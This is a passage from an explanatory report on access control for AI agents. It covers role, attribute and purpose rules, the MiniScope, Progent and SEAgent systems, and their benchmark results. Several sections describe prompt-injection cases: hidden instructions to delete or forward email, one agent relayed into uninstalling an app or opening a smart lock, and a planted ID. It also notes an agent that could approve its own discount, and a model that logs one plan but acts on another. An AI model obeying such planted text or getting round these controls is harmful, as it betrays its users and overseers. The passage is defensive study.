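Microsoft describes how agents accumulate access. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it needs write access too. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants broader access than it intended.

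Job roles can give an agent access to the right systems but let it do too much in them. The bid agent needs customer records, contracts and the price model, and it can open exactly those three systems if it holds both the salesperson and finance analyst roles. But if salespeople may also request discounts and analysts may approve them, the agent could approve its own requests.

Task roles for the bid agent might look like this:

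| Role | Allows | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bid research | Read customer records and contracts; get a price from the pricing tool | Seeing margins; changing or exporting records |
| Proposal drafting | Create and edit drafts in the proposals folder | Sending or approving proposals |
| Proposal delivery | Send an approved proposal to the customer | Editing or approving proposals |

The agent would start with the research role and add the drafting role once it had the information it needed. After a salesperson approved the proposal, the firm's software would turn off both roles and turn on the delivery role. The firm would also add a constraint that no account with any of these roles may hold the role that approves discounts.

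Microsoft warns that the risk often comes from combining roles that are each reasonable on their own. For example, an agent with both the research and delivery roles active could read one customer's contract and send it to another customer. Keeping the two roles in separate sessions helps, but the contract may stay in the agent's context after the research role is turned off.

### Where roles fall short

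A role sets an upper limit on what its holder may do, regardless of the current request. If a salesperson asks for a proposal for one customer, the research role still lets the agent read every customer's contracts. Ferraiolo and Kuhn wrote their rules as "only if" conditions so that a system could add restrictions. For example, a trainee might have the supervisor role but be able to use only part of it.

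Roles also don't control the order of operations. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a purchase request that must go through several steps before it becomes an order, and they leave such sequences to other controls built on top of roles. Similarly, the delivery role in the table can allow the agent to use the sending tool, but the tool itself must check that someone has approved the proposal.

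*LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) compared access control methods on rules of this kind, using synthetic data about homework. One rule let only the author of a piece of homework submit it, and another let a teacher grade it only after at least two reviews. Role-based control was right 14.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a language model trained on examples generated from the same policies. Roles can't express these rules, but 14.5% is still suspiciously low. Every decision was either "allow" or "deny", so always giving the more common answer would have scored at least 50%. The result is therefore poor evidence of how much worse roles would do in a real organisation.

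**Narrower permissions require more roles.** If the firm restricted the research role by region and product line, it would need 30 versions to cover six regions and five product lines. With a separate role for each of its 400 customers, it would need 400. Sandhu and colleagues described large systems with hundreds or thousands of roles. That many would be hard to review, which undermines the main reason for using roles. Attribute-based access control avoids this by checking details of each request, such as the customer's region, against a general rule.

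**Separation of duties** prevents one person from completing a sensitive process alone, such as both initiating and authorising a payment. Ferraiolo and Kuhn distinguish a static version, in which nobody may hold both roles, from a dynamic one, in which someone may hold both but can't authorise a payment they initiated. The dynamic version is more flexible, but the system has to check the user's identity as well as their role. Otherwise, someone with both roles could authorise their own payment without breaking a role rule.

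Both versions work only if the system can tell which identifiers belong to the same individual. Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation breaks down if one individual has two user identifiers. This can easily happen with an agent. The bid agent might request a discount through a salesperson's login and approve it through its own service account. The system would treat these as two users, each with one permitted role.

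Using two agents may not solve the problem. An orchestrating agent could tell one to request the discount and the other to approve it. Both agents might also read the same tender document and follow an instruction hidden in it. For sensitive approvals, the firm should either count agents under common control as one user or require a person to approve.

### Fitting permissions to a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works out permissions from the agent's plan instead of its job. It uses the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already define, and arranges them in a hierarchy inspired by role hierarchies. MiniScope places one scope above another if it allows everything the other does and more. The scopes' names don't reliably show this order. In Outlook, for example, "Mail.ReadWrite" appears to include everything in "Mail.Read" but doesn't.

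The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. Let x<sub>v</sub> be 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and let O<sub>v</sub> be the operations that v allows. MiniScope then solves

minimise Σ<sub>v</sub> cost(v) · x<sub>v</sub>

subject to Σ<sub>v : e ∈ O<sub>v</sub></sub> x<sub>v</sub> ≥ 1 for every planned call e.

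The constraint requires that each call have at least one selected scope that allows it. Zhu and colleagues give each scope a penalty based on the number of operations it allows.

Suppose the bid agent needs to read a contract's text and its renewal date. One scope covers reading the text and two other operations, and another covers reading the date and two others. A third covers both reads and two other operations. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would select the first two, which cover six operations in total. MiniScope would select the third, which covers four. Such choices are common in practice. For example, 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations can be authorised through more than one path in the hierarchy.

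Counting operations is a rough measure of risk, because a scope that can delete ten kinds of record counts the same as one that can read them. Several sets of scopes may also tie for the lowest count. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best solution is unique. One tied set might expose contracts and another customer records, and the formula doesn't rank one above the other.

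MiniScope starts with no permissions and asks the user to approve new ones once, for the session, or permanently. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks every call. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a reply to an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope has to ask for much wider access to Gmail, which the user can notice and refuse. If the agent already had permission to delete emails, MiniScope wouldn't stop it.

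Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with synthetic requests for ten real applications and compared its choices with those of language models instructed to choose the least access necessary. Commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched MiniScope's choices 70–83% of the time, while two open-weight models did so 20–34% of the time. GPT-5's choices allowed on average 3–12% more operations than MiniScope's, depending on the type of task. For tasks across several applications, the choices of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, allowed more than twice as many operations as MiniScope's. The comparison used MiniScope's own choices as the standard, so no model could score higher than MiniScope, and newer models might come closer.

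Zhu and colleagues found that six of the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when it needed only 32. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar permissions included changing and deleting items, although the interface advertised only reading. These findings date from December 2025, so the connectors may have changed since.

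MiniScope made agents only 1–6% slower, but it interrupts users with confirmation prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests triggered a prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. People who get used to these prompts may approve them without reading.

MiniScope also accepts the agent's plan as its starting point, so a plan that does more than the task requires leads to a request for more access. According to Zhou and Zhang, this approach depends mainly on the range of available plans and how finely the roles are divided.

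### Combining a role with task limits

Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, propose limiting an agent's tools by its role and then further by the current step of its task. If R is the set of tools the role allows and T<sub>k</sub> is the set for step k, the agent can use only R ∩ T<sub>k</sub> during that step. In their example, an agent with the role "DataReader" gets tools for reading and summarising a file. If its plan also includes sending a message, the system refuses, because the role doesn't allow communication. The firm can log each action against a role, which helps auditors.

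One weakness of the proposal is that the planner, usually a language model, assigns the role. It could choose a role that doesn't fit the task, and checking that the tools fit the role wouldn't catch the mistake. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's second condition would help, since an administrator could decide in advance which roles each agent may hold.

Del Rosario and colleagues also describe how CrewAI, a framework for building agents, already limits tools by task. If a developer lists tools for a task, the agent can use only those. If the developer doesn't define a list, the agent can use all of its tools, so forgetting to set a limit gives it more access. Del Rosario and colleagues don't measure how much their combined approach would reduce excess access.

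Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* outlines a similar design that also bans particular combinations of permissions. Such bans would address Microsoft's concern about roles that are reasonable separately but dangerous together. For the bid agent, the firm could ban any session that can both read contracts and send email outside the company.

### Whether language models can apply role rules

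A firm might describe the roles in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested this with questions about databases. They defined four roles for each database in two existing collections, Spider and BIRD, ranging from full access down to just a few tables. A model had to write a database query if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise. The test covered 233 databases and about 55,000 queries.

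Klisura and colleagues scored refusals with F1, which combines precision (how many refusals were correct) and recall (how many forbidden requests the model refused). A perfect score is 1. They compared a single model that both decided and wrote the query with a two-step system, in which one model wrote the query and another checked it against the role. These are the scores without worked examples in the prompt:

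| Model | Spider, one step | Spider, two steps | BIRD, one step | BIRD, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

The separate check helped every model here, but not in every condition. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini did worse with two steps than with one on both collections. Even its score of 0.877 on Spider came with a recall of 0.862, so about 14% of forbidden requests got through.

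Longer policies made the models less reliable. On BIRD, the two-step system's score fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones. Training a model on the rules helped mainly with databases like those in the training data. Mistral 7B trained on Spider data scored 0.933 on Spider but only 0.663 on BIRD. Klisura and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark based on organisational hierarchies, on which even GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules interacted.

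These models are small or old by late 2026 standards, so current ones may do much better. But an ordinary program produced the test's correct answers by comparing each query's tables and columns with the role's permissions. A firm can put the same kind of program at the enforcement point, where it will apply the role correctly regardless of the policy's length or what the model has read. Telling the agent its role is still useful because the agent can then avoid planning steps that the system will refuse.

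## Attribute-based access control: rules computed for each request

In attribute-based access control, a single rule such as "the agent may read a customer's contracts while it works on a bid for that customer" can replace the 400 customer-specific roles that the bid agent might otherwise need. The system evaluates the rule when each request arrives, using facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances.

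### The decision function

Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, set out the model for US federal agencies. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "department: sales". The decision is a function

d(s, r, o, e) ∈ {allow, refuse},

where s stands for the subject's attributes, r for the resource's attributes, o for the operation and e for conditions such as the time or the current threat level. The policy is a logical formula over these values. Role-based access control is the special case in which the formula looks only at the subject's role.

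Suppose the firm wants the bid agent to read the price model only for a named open bid, for a user assigned to that bid, and before its deadline. If b is the bid, the rule is

allow(read, price model) ⇔ b.status = open ∧ user ∈ b.team ∧ now < b.deadline.

A salesperson, Ana, is assigned to bid 212, which is due on Friday 9 October at 17:00. The agent requests the price model twice on her behalf.

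| Condition | Thursday, 10:00 | The next Monday, 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Bid 212 is open | true | true, because nobody has closed it |
| Ana is on the bid's team | true | true |
| The deadline has not passed | true | false |
| Decision | allow | refuse |

The agent's account and role are the same on both days, so a role alone would have allowed both requests. Nobody has to edit the rule when a bid opens or a salesperson joins a team, because the bid register already holds those facts. A resource's owner can therefore set a rule without knowing who will need access, which Hu and colleagues regard as one of the model's main benefits.

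The rule controls only what the agent can read. Ana still can't open the price model herself, so the firm needs another control to stop the agent from revealing the margins to her, which would make it a confused deputy.

### Attributes that an agent adds

Hu and colleagues allow the subject to be software, but they warn that if software logs in with its own credential, the system can't tell which person is behind a request. The user therefore has to be a separate attribute. Hu and colleagues also treat an operation as a single value, such as "read", with no attributes of its own. That is too simple for an agent's tool call, because whether "send email" is safe depends on the recipient and the content.

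| Attribute | Reliable source | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| User the agent acts for | The user's login | Use only bids assigned to this user |
| Agent's owner | The firm's list of agents | Refuse everything if the owner has left |
| Task | The system that started the job | Read contracts only for this bid's customer |
| Tool and its arguments | The intercepted call | Email only the customer's registered address |
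| What the agent has already read | The enforcement point's log | Require approval for outside email after it reads margins |

The purpose of a request can also be an attribute, although it is harder to verify than a login or a recipient's address.

### Checking a single call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments. A rule might allow "send email" when the recipient is one particular address. Progent checks the rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and blocks the call if no rule matches. It normally tells the agent why it blocked the call, so the agent can try something else.

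A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes allowing the agent to read messages and post to Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
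3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posting to that name. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. One of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If it fools the model into proposing permission to send email, that is another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, distinguishes narrowing from widening. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent accepts a new policy P′ without approval only if

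A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An organisation can also write fixed rules that apply to every task. If a fixed rule forbids a call, the task's policy can't allow it. If no fixed rule covers the call, Progent passes it to the task's policy, which may allow it. This is a weaker guarantee than the one Shi and colleagues state, which is that the agent can never do more than the fixed rules allow. A firm that never wants design files to leave therefore needs a fixed rule that forbids it.

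### Checking a sequence of calls

Some calls are harmless alone but not together. The bid agent may read the price model, and it may email a customer. If it does both, the email could contain the firm's margins. To catch this, the decision function needs the session's history h as another input:

d(s, r, o, e, h).

A rule that refuses all outside email once the agent has read the price model would also stop the agent from sending proposals, which is its job. The firm could instead require a person to approve the email, or give the agent the pricing tool described earlier so that it never sees the margins.

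Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built SEAgent around such sequences. It records each round of work as a graph. The points are users, agents, tools and databases, and the arrows show information passing between them. Each tool has five labels:

| Label | Values |
|---|---|
| What it acts on | local system, external service, physical device |
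| Action | read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity | low, moderate, high |
| Privacy of its output | general, personal |
| Integrity of its output | trusted, unfiltered |

Agents have an integrity label, and databases have integrity and privacy labels. A rule describes a path through the graph and the labels that make it dangerous. The test version had four rules, which blocked

- unfiltered outside content from leading to a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity
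- highly sensitive personal data from leading to an email
- an unfiltered database from leading to any tool above low sensitivity
- an unverified agent from leading to any tool above low sensitivity, even through another agent.

For example, a text message tells an SMS agent to have the settings agent uninstall Slack. The SMS agent passes this on, and the settings agent calls the uninstall tool. A check of only that last call would show a settings agent changing a setting. SEAgent blocks the call because it traces the request back to an outside message. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows a call but Progent blocks it, so a forgotten rule can let a harmful call through in SEAgent or interrupt a legitimate task in Progent.

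The first rule would interfere with the bid agent's ordinary work. If the agent downloads a tender from a customer's website and then emails a proposal, unfiltered outside content has led to an action of moderate sensitivity, so SEAgent would block the email until somebody added an exception.

Deciding how long to keep the history is also hard. If SEAgent kept it indefinitely, a web search in the morning could make an unrelated request in the afternoon look suspicious. If it cleared the graph but kept the agent's context, a planted instruction could remain there with no record of its source. SEAgent clears both after each round, and a memory component then retrieves relevant earlier material along with the links to its original sources.

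History can also cover more than one agent. Zhou and Zhang point out that if several agents share a limit, such as a budget for discounts, the system must check what remains and reserve it in one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents could each see that one discount was left and both use it.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's tool calls, both singly and in sequence, against fixed rules. A small program beside the agent sends each proposed call to a central server, which applies the rules. The server can also have a language model assess the call, and can pass it to a person. The program then enforces the decision. Rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments, the target address and the session's history. Staff can see which rules matched each call and adjust the rules.

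This could suit a firm with many agents, because it puts their rules and logs in one place. Luo and colleagues say that connecting an agent takes about ten lines of code, but they report no attack tests, task-completion rates or delays. Their comparison with other systems lists features, so it doesn't show whether adding a model and a person improves decisions. They leave protection for groups of agents to future work.

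### Test results

The main shared test for Progent and SEAgent is AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

| | Progent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on AgentDojo | Fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Fell from 39.1% to 0% |
| Attack success on another test | Fell from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB | Fell from 7–80%, depending on the attack, to 0% on InjecAgent |
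| Task completion | Roughly unchanged on AgentDojo and ASB | Not reported on AgentDojo; on API-Bank, 68.3% with SEAgent and 73.0% without |
| Overhead | No timings reported | On API-Bank, about a third more tokens and 1–4 extra seconds per task |

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026 standards, to run the agent and write the policies. Newer agents may have a lower attack rate even without Progent. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it.

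Progent's 1.0% rate comes from a setting in which the approver accepted every expansion, which Shi and colleagues chose as a worst case. The solver's check therefore had no practical effect, and the result mostly measures how well the model wrote policies. Keeping the first policy fixed gave a rate of 2.5%. Human review brought the rate to 0%, but the experiment assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject malicious recipients, and real employees might be less careful.

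Only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval. A task can involve many updates, so this figure doesn't show how often Progent would interrupt a user.

There is good evidence that access rules should cover a tool call's arguments. Progent, which checks them, did better on both security and task completion than a method that selected whole tools before the task began. If an agent needs to send one email, the whole-tool method has to allow all email or none.

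SEAgent's perfect scores depended on people correcting the tools' labels. Its effect on task completion is less clear. In a version of API-Bank that put each task into a single request, SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent and raised only two false alarms. With its memory component on, it completed 50% of two-tool tasks, compared with 74% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call the overall difference modest and attribute much of the extra token use to API-Bank's short conversations, in which the memory component can save few tokens.

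The researchers also tested SEAgent on travel and mortgage tasks involving several agents. It completed more tasks and used fewer tokens than the comparison system, but the researchers had switched off its labels and rules, so the results do not show how enforcement affects task completion or token use. Their only evidence that SEAgent stops one agent from misusing another is a case in which a web-search agent tries to get a smart-lock agent to open the front door.

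### When attributes are wrong

A correct rule can still give the wrong answer if an attribute is wrong. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 and human annotators label 80 tools separately. Overall agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). Kappa was only 0.77 for sensitivity, which three of the four rules use to identify dangerous actions. The model gave a tool for opening web pages low sensitivity, while people gave it moderate sensitivity because it could lead to a phishing site. With the model's label, SEAgent would have let some attacks through. To address this, Ji and colleagues have people review the labels, which they say takes much less work than labelling every tool by hand.

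Relabelling caused two false alarms in Ji and colleagues' tests. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would prevent the false alarms, but it would also let a planted instruction through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. A narrower exception for particular actions would be safer.

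Attributes can also be out of date, because a system may save time by storing a copy of an attribute instead of looking it up for each request. Hu and colleagues warn that the copy won't reflect a change until the next refresh. If Ana leaves the bid team at noon and the copy refreshes at midnight, the agent can still read the price model for her until then. Hu and colleagues leave organisations to weigh this risk against speed, but they also describe recording how fresh and reliable each attribute is. A rule could then refuse to use an old value for the price model but accept it for a public brochure.

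### When the agent supplies its own attributes

Hu and colleagues say that people should not be able to change their own clearance or alter a resource's attributes to get access to it. The equivalent mistake with an agent is to let the model state which user or task it is working for. If the bid agent can fill in the bid number, a planted instruction could make it name any open bid that Ana is assigned to, so the number should come from the system that started the job. In AgentGuard, the agent's side supplies the identity, role and trust level, so the firm has to make sure ordinary software sets these values and the language model can't change them.

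It is less clear whether access rules should use tool arguments. Ji and colleagues left them out of their four main rules because an attacker may influence the arguments, while Progent relies on them. I think each approach makes sense for different checks.

An argument is reliable evidence of what a call will do, but not of what the user wanted. If the recipient is Bob, the message goes to Bob, even if the user didn't want him to have it. In one of Ji and colleagues' attacks on another system, a homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker plants a different ID in the message, so the agent makes the expected call with the wrong person's ID. A rule about arguments would help only if the permitted ID came from a source the attacker couldn't change.

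### When the policy is wrong

Language models can write a policy for each task so that staff don't have to, but the policy may not match what the user meant. Suppose Ana asks the agent to send a proposal to the customer, and the model writes a policy that allows email to anyone at the customer's company. Progent's solver wouldn't flag this, because it compares each new policy with the previous one and can't compare the first policy with Ana's intention. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an unclear request or a mistaken approval can lead to excessive permissions. For sensitive work, they offer a setting where a person reviews the first policy and every expansion.

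*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the related objection that malicious tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its restrictions. The solver's check is a good safeguard if somebody reviews expansions properly, but it offers no protection if the firm approves them automatically.

Policies written by people can also become hard to review. An auditor can list what each role allows, but what an attribute-based policy allows depends on the attribute values at the time of the request. Hu and colleagues note that finding out who can open a resource may require simulating a request from every known user. For an agent, the simulation would also have to cover tasks, arguments and session histories, which is impractical. A firm can still check something narrower, such as whether any rule lets the bid agent send design files outside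 the company. It can also use a role to set the most an agent can access, and use attributes only to restrict that access further.

*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed rules and yes-or-no decisions are too rigid for agents. It proposes a separate reasoning engine that considers the relationship, setting and apparent intention behind a request. In the paper's example, a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask for a summary of a financial report. The manager gets a detailed summary with specific figures and client information, while the analyst gets a general overview without client names or sensitive figures. Partial answers are useful, but a firm can often produce them by using fixed rules to direct different users to different tools. Intention would be another uncertain attribute, and the paper reports no experiments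 showing that the engine could judge it reliably.

### What the benchmarks leave untested

The benchmarks supply a fixed set of tools and tasks. A company's access decisions would also depend on staff lists, bid registers and customer records that different departments maintain. None of the three systems' evaluations measures how often errors or delays in such records cause wrong decisions, or follows a policy over months as staff add exceptions. SEAgent lets a user permanently allow a pattern it has flagged, so one hurried approval could let harmful actions through long afterwards.

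Attack success also doesn't measure every leak of confidential information. Progent doesn't check an agent's written answers, so the bid agent could tell Ana the margins without making a forbidden call. Progent also can't stop attacks that use only the permissions the task needs. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, which steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel.

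An agent with a low attack success rate can still have broad permissions. It might ignore every planted instruction in a test and still be able to open all the firm's design files. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend measuring which unauthorised actions remain possible as well as what the agent does. For the bid agent, that would mean trying forbidden calls directly at the enforcement point, using real accounts and current company records.

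## Purpose-based access control: permission tied to the reason for access

Suppose Ana asks the bid agent to turn bid 212 into slides that teach new salespeople how the firm sets its prices. The bid is open, Ana is on its team and the deadline hasn't passed, so the attribute rule lets the agent read the price model. But the firm gave the agent that access for preparing bids, not for training salespeople. Purpose-based access control would block this request, because it allows access only if the reason for it matches the purposes permitted for the data.

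### Purposes stored with the data

Purpose-based access control comes from privacy research. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed databases that would protect confidentiality as doctors promise to in the Hippocratic Oath. Such a database would store personal information together with the purposes for which an organisation collected it, run only queries consistent with those purposes, and delete the information once it had served them.

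Their example is an online bookseller with two tables of rules. For each purpose and piece of data, the first table lists who outside the company may receive the data and how long the company may keep it. The second lists which users or programs may access it. For a purchase, the company gives the customer's name and address to a delivery firm and keeps them for a month. For recommendations, it keeps the list of books for ten years. The program that charges the customer's card can read the name and card number, but not the address or the books.

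The level of detail at which a database records consent matters. A customer might accept telemarketing calls at home but not at work. If the database records consent only once per customer, a telemarketing query could return both phone numbers.

Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, worked on a model that attaches intended uses to each piece of data. Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (2008), set out the exact test. Purposes form a tree, with general purposes above specific ones. The firm in the running example might use this tree:

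- business
  - sales
    - prepare bid
      - calculate discount
    - train sales staff
  - finance

Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes, A, and a set of prohibited purposes, N. A↓ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree. N↕ contains the prohibited purposes, everything below them and everything above them. The system allows a request with purpose p only if

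p ∈ A↓ − N↕.

Suppose the firm allows "sales" for the price model but prohibits "train sales staff".

| Purpose of the request | In A↓? | In N↕? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| prepare bid | yes | no | allow |
| calculate discount | yes | no | allow |
| train sales staff | yes | yes | refuse |
| sales | yes | yes | refuse |
| finance | no | no | refuse |

The system refuses "sales", even though the firm explicitly allowed it, because sales includes training, which is prohibited. Otherwise, someone could get around the prohibition by stating a broader purpose. It refuses "finance" because the firm hasn't allowed that purpose, and the finance analyst can't use the price model until it does.

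Byun and Li show that the prohibited set isn't necessary, because a longer list of allowed purposes can always replace it. But a prohibition protects against later mistakes. If an administrator adds "business" to the allowed purposes, the system will still refuse access for training.

A firm can attach purposes to a whole table, a column, a row or a single value. For example, it could allow one customer's figures to be used only for that customer's bids. The database then rewrites each query to leave out data that isn't allowed for the query's purpose. An agent may need to be told that data was left out, or it might calculate an average discount from a fraction of the customers and present it as the average for all of them.

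### How the system learns the purpose

The test works only if the system has the correct access purpose, p. Byun and Li considered determining it by asking users, registering a purpose for each application, or inferring it from context.

In this system, users add the purpose to each query, as in "SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing". Because this alone would require complete trust in users, the system also checks whether the user's role permits the purpose. The check can include other attributes. In one example, only marketing staff who send out service updates can give that purpose, and only between 9 am and 5 pm.

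This would stop a salesperson from claiming to work on finance. But if Ana's role covers both bids and training, she can still state the wrong purpose. With an agent, a planted instruction could also lead the model to give a false purpose, just as it might give a false bid number.

Registering a purpose for each application avoids relying on the user to state the purpose truthfully. It suits a program that does only one thing, but Byun and Li rule it out for complex applications that use data for several purposes. If the firm registered the bid agent for "prepare bid", the database would treat every query from the agent as part of a bid, including the ones for Ana's training slides.

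Tschantz, Datta and Wing point out in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012) that people acting in a role can do things that don't fit its purpose. A hospital may accept this and let doctors open any record, because refusing access in an emergency could be dangerous. It has to look for misuse afterwards.

A system can also infer the purpose. If a shipping employee uses the shipping program during working hours to look up an address, the purpose is probably shipping. Byun and Li warn that inferring purpose both accurately and efficiently may be hard. Sheppard and co-authors proposed taking the purpose from the workflow in which the access happens. Agrawal and colleagues' design would compare each query with earlier queries for the same stated purpose and flag unusual ones. This could produce false alarms and overlook misuse that resembles ordinary work.

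The workflow is probably the best source for the bid agent's purpose. The firm's software could set the purpose when it starts the job, as with the bid number. This still wouldn't show that everything the agent did during the job was for the bid.

### Purpose as part of a plan

Tschantz and colleagues asked what it means for an action to be for a purpose. In their example, a hospital doctor sends a patient's X-ray for analysis to a private practice that the doctor owns. The hospital allows this for treatment but not for profit.

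They argue that an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose. The action doesn't have to succeed, since a test ordered for treatment may find nothing. It also doesn't have to be the only option, since either of two tests might lead to a diagnosis. But if the plan would work just as well without the action, the action isn't for that purpose.

They represent planning as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making decisions when the results are uncertain. Let r<sub>p</sub>(s, a) measure how much action a serves purpose p in state s. Someone planning only for p chooses actions that maximise the expected value of

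Σ<sub>i</sub> γ<sup>i</sup> r<sub>p</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>),

where i counts the steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later benefits count for less.

In the example, a diagnosis is worth 12, and there is a 90% chance that the X-ray will immediately show the doctor what is wrong. If it does, making the diagnosis at the next step is worth 12γ, while sending the X-ray away first reduces this to 12γ². With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, diagnosing at the next step is worth 10.8 and sending the X-ray first is worth 9.72. A doctor planning only for treatment would never send the X-ray in that case, so an auditor who sees that the doctor sent it has found a violation.

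If the X-ray is unclear, sending it away makes sense for both treatment and profit, so the log doesn't show the doctor's motive. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that an audit can prove someone broke a rule limiting them to one purpose, but proving compliance is practically impossible.

A survey asked people about a hospital employee who shared a patient's record under a rule allowing this only for treatment. When the employee planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% of the 187 people in the analysis said the employee had obeyed the rule. When the employee planned to cut costs but the treatment succeeded, 71% said the employee had broken it. Most people judged the plan rather than the outcome, although the questions mentioned plans and may have encouraged them to do so.

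*Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) extended the earlier account from actions to the use of information. It includes an "artificially intelligent computer" among the things that can plan for a purpose. One of its definitions of compliance depends on how the planner chose its actions, and the other only on whether its behaviour fits a permitted plan. The paper bases its audit on the second definition because an auditor can't observe what someone is thinking.

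For example, an advertising network has promised not to use gender to choose adverts. One advert scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another scores 3 with women and 9 with men, and a neutral one scores 7 with everyone. If the network ignored gender and had equal numbers of men and women, it would expect an average score of 6 from either targeted advert, so it would show the neutral one. If it consistently shows women the first advert and men the second, it is using gender.

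AI agents often write out their plans, which a firm can log as useful evidence of purpose. This may make agents easier to audit than people, but a logged plan doesn't prove the purpose, because a model may write one plan and act on something else, or a planted instruction may have shaped the plan.

The firm can run the agent again with the restricted information changed, which it can't do with an employee. It could have the agent make Ana's slides several times with one set of margins and several times with another. If the slides differed consistently between the two groups of runs, the agent would be using the margins. The repetition is necessary because a model's output can vary even when its input stays the same.

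Applying the full mathematical model to a real workplace would be difficult. Tschantz and colleagues simulated a doctor deciding whether to read patients' records. The model had 1,088 states when the doctor could remember two previous actions and 16,250 with three. An audit of the larger version could take up to 70 minutes on a laptop of the time.

### Certificates based on the user's request

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that limits an agent to what its user has just asked for. A gateway between the agent and the firm's systems enforces this limit. If Ana asks for a summary of one customer's contracts from 2025, the gateway would stop the agent from exporting them, even though the agent's account can export contracts.

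1. The gateway takes the request only from Ana's authenticated message. Text in attachments, web pages, tool results or the agent's memory can't add to it.
2. A program or language model turns the request into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of the actions and data that the request justifies. This one would cover reading and summarising that customer's 2025 contracts, and exclude changes and exports.
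3. The gateway removes tools that the certificate doesn't cover from the agent's list. The agent therefore doesn't see the export tool.
4. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway checks the tool, the data and the estimated effect against the certificate. It would refuse a call for the 2024 contracts, even though the reading tool is on the list.

The last check can also catch a wrong amount. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a user asks for a new entry of 23.50 and the agent proposes 2350. Even if a call fits the certificate, the gateway may save it as a draft or ask for confirmation instead of carrying it out.

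Some requests need more than one certificate. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user approves, the first certificate covers only the search. After the user chooses a record, the gateway issues a second certificate for the deletion.

#### Why a certificate can't add permissions

The agent sees only the tools that both its ordinary permissions and its certificate allow. The same logic applies to each call:

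allow(call) ⇒ permitted(call) ∧ valid(certificate) ∧ covered(call, certificate).

Access requires the ordinary permissions as well as the other conditions, so adding a condition can remove access but never grant it. An agent whose account can't open the source code still can't open it, even if a certificate covers it by mistake. This is stricter than Progent, where a policy written for one task can allow a call that the fixed rules don't mention.

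However, a certificate may be too broad. One that covered everything would leave the bid agent with access to all five systems. The agent will stay within Ana's request only if the certificate is accurate, the estimate of what each call will do is reliable, and every call goes through the gateway.

#### What the tests found

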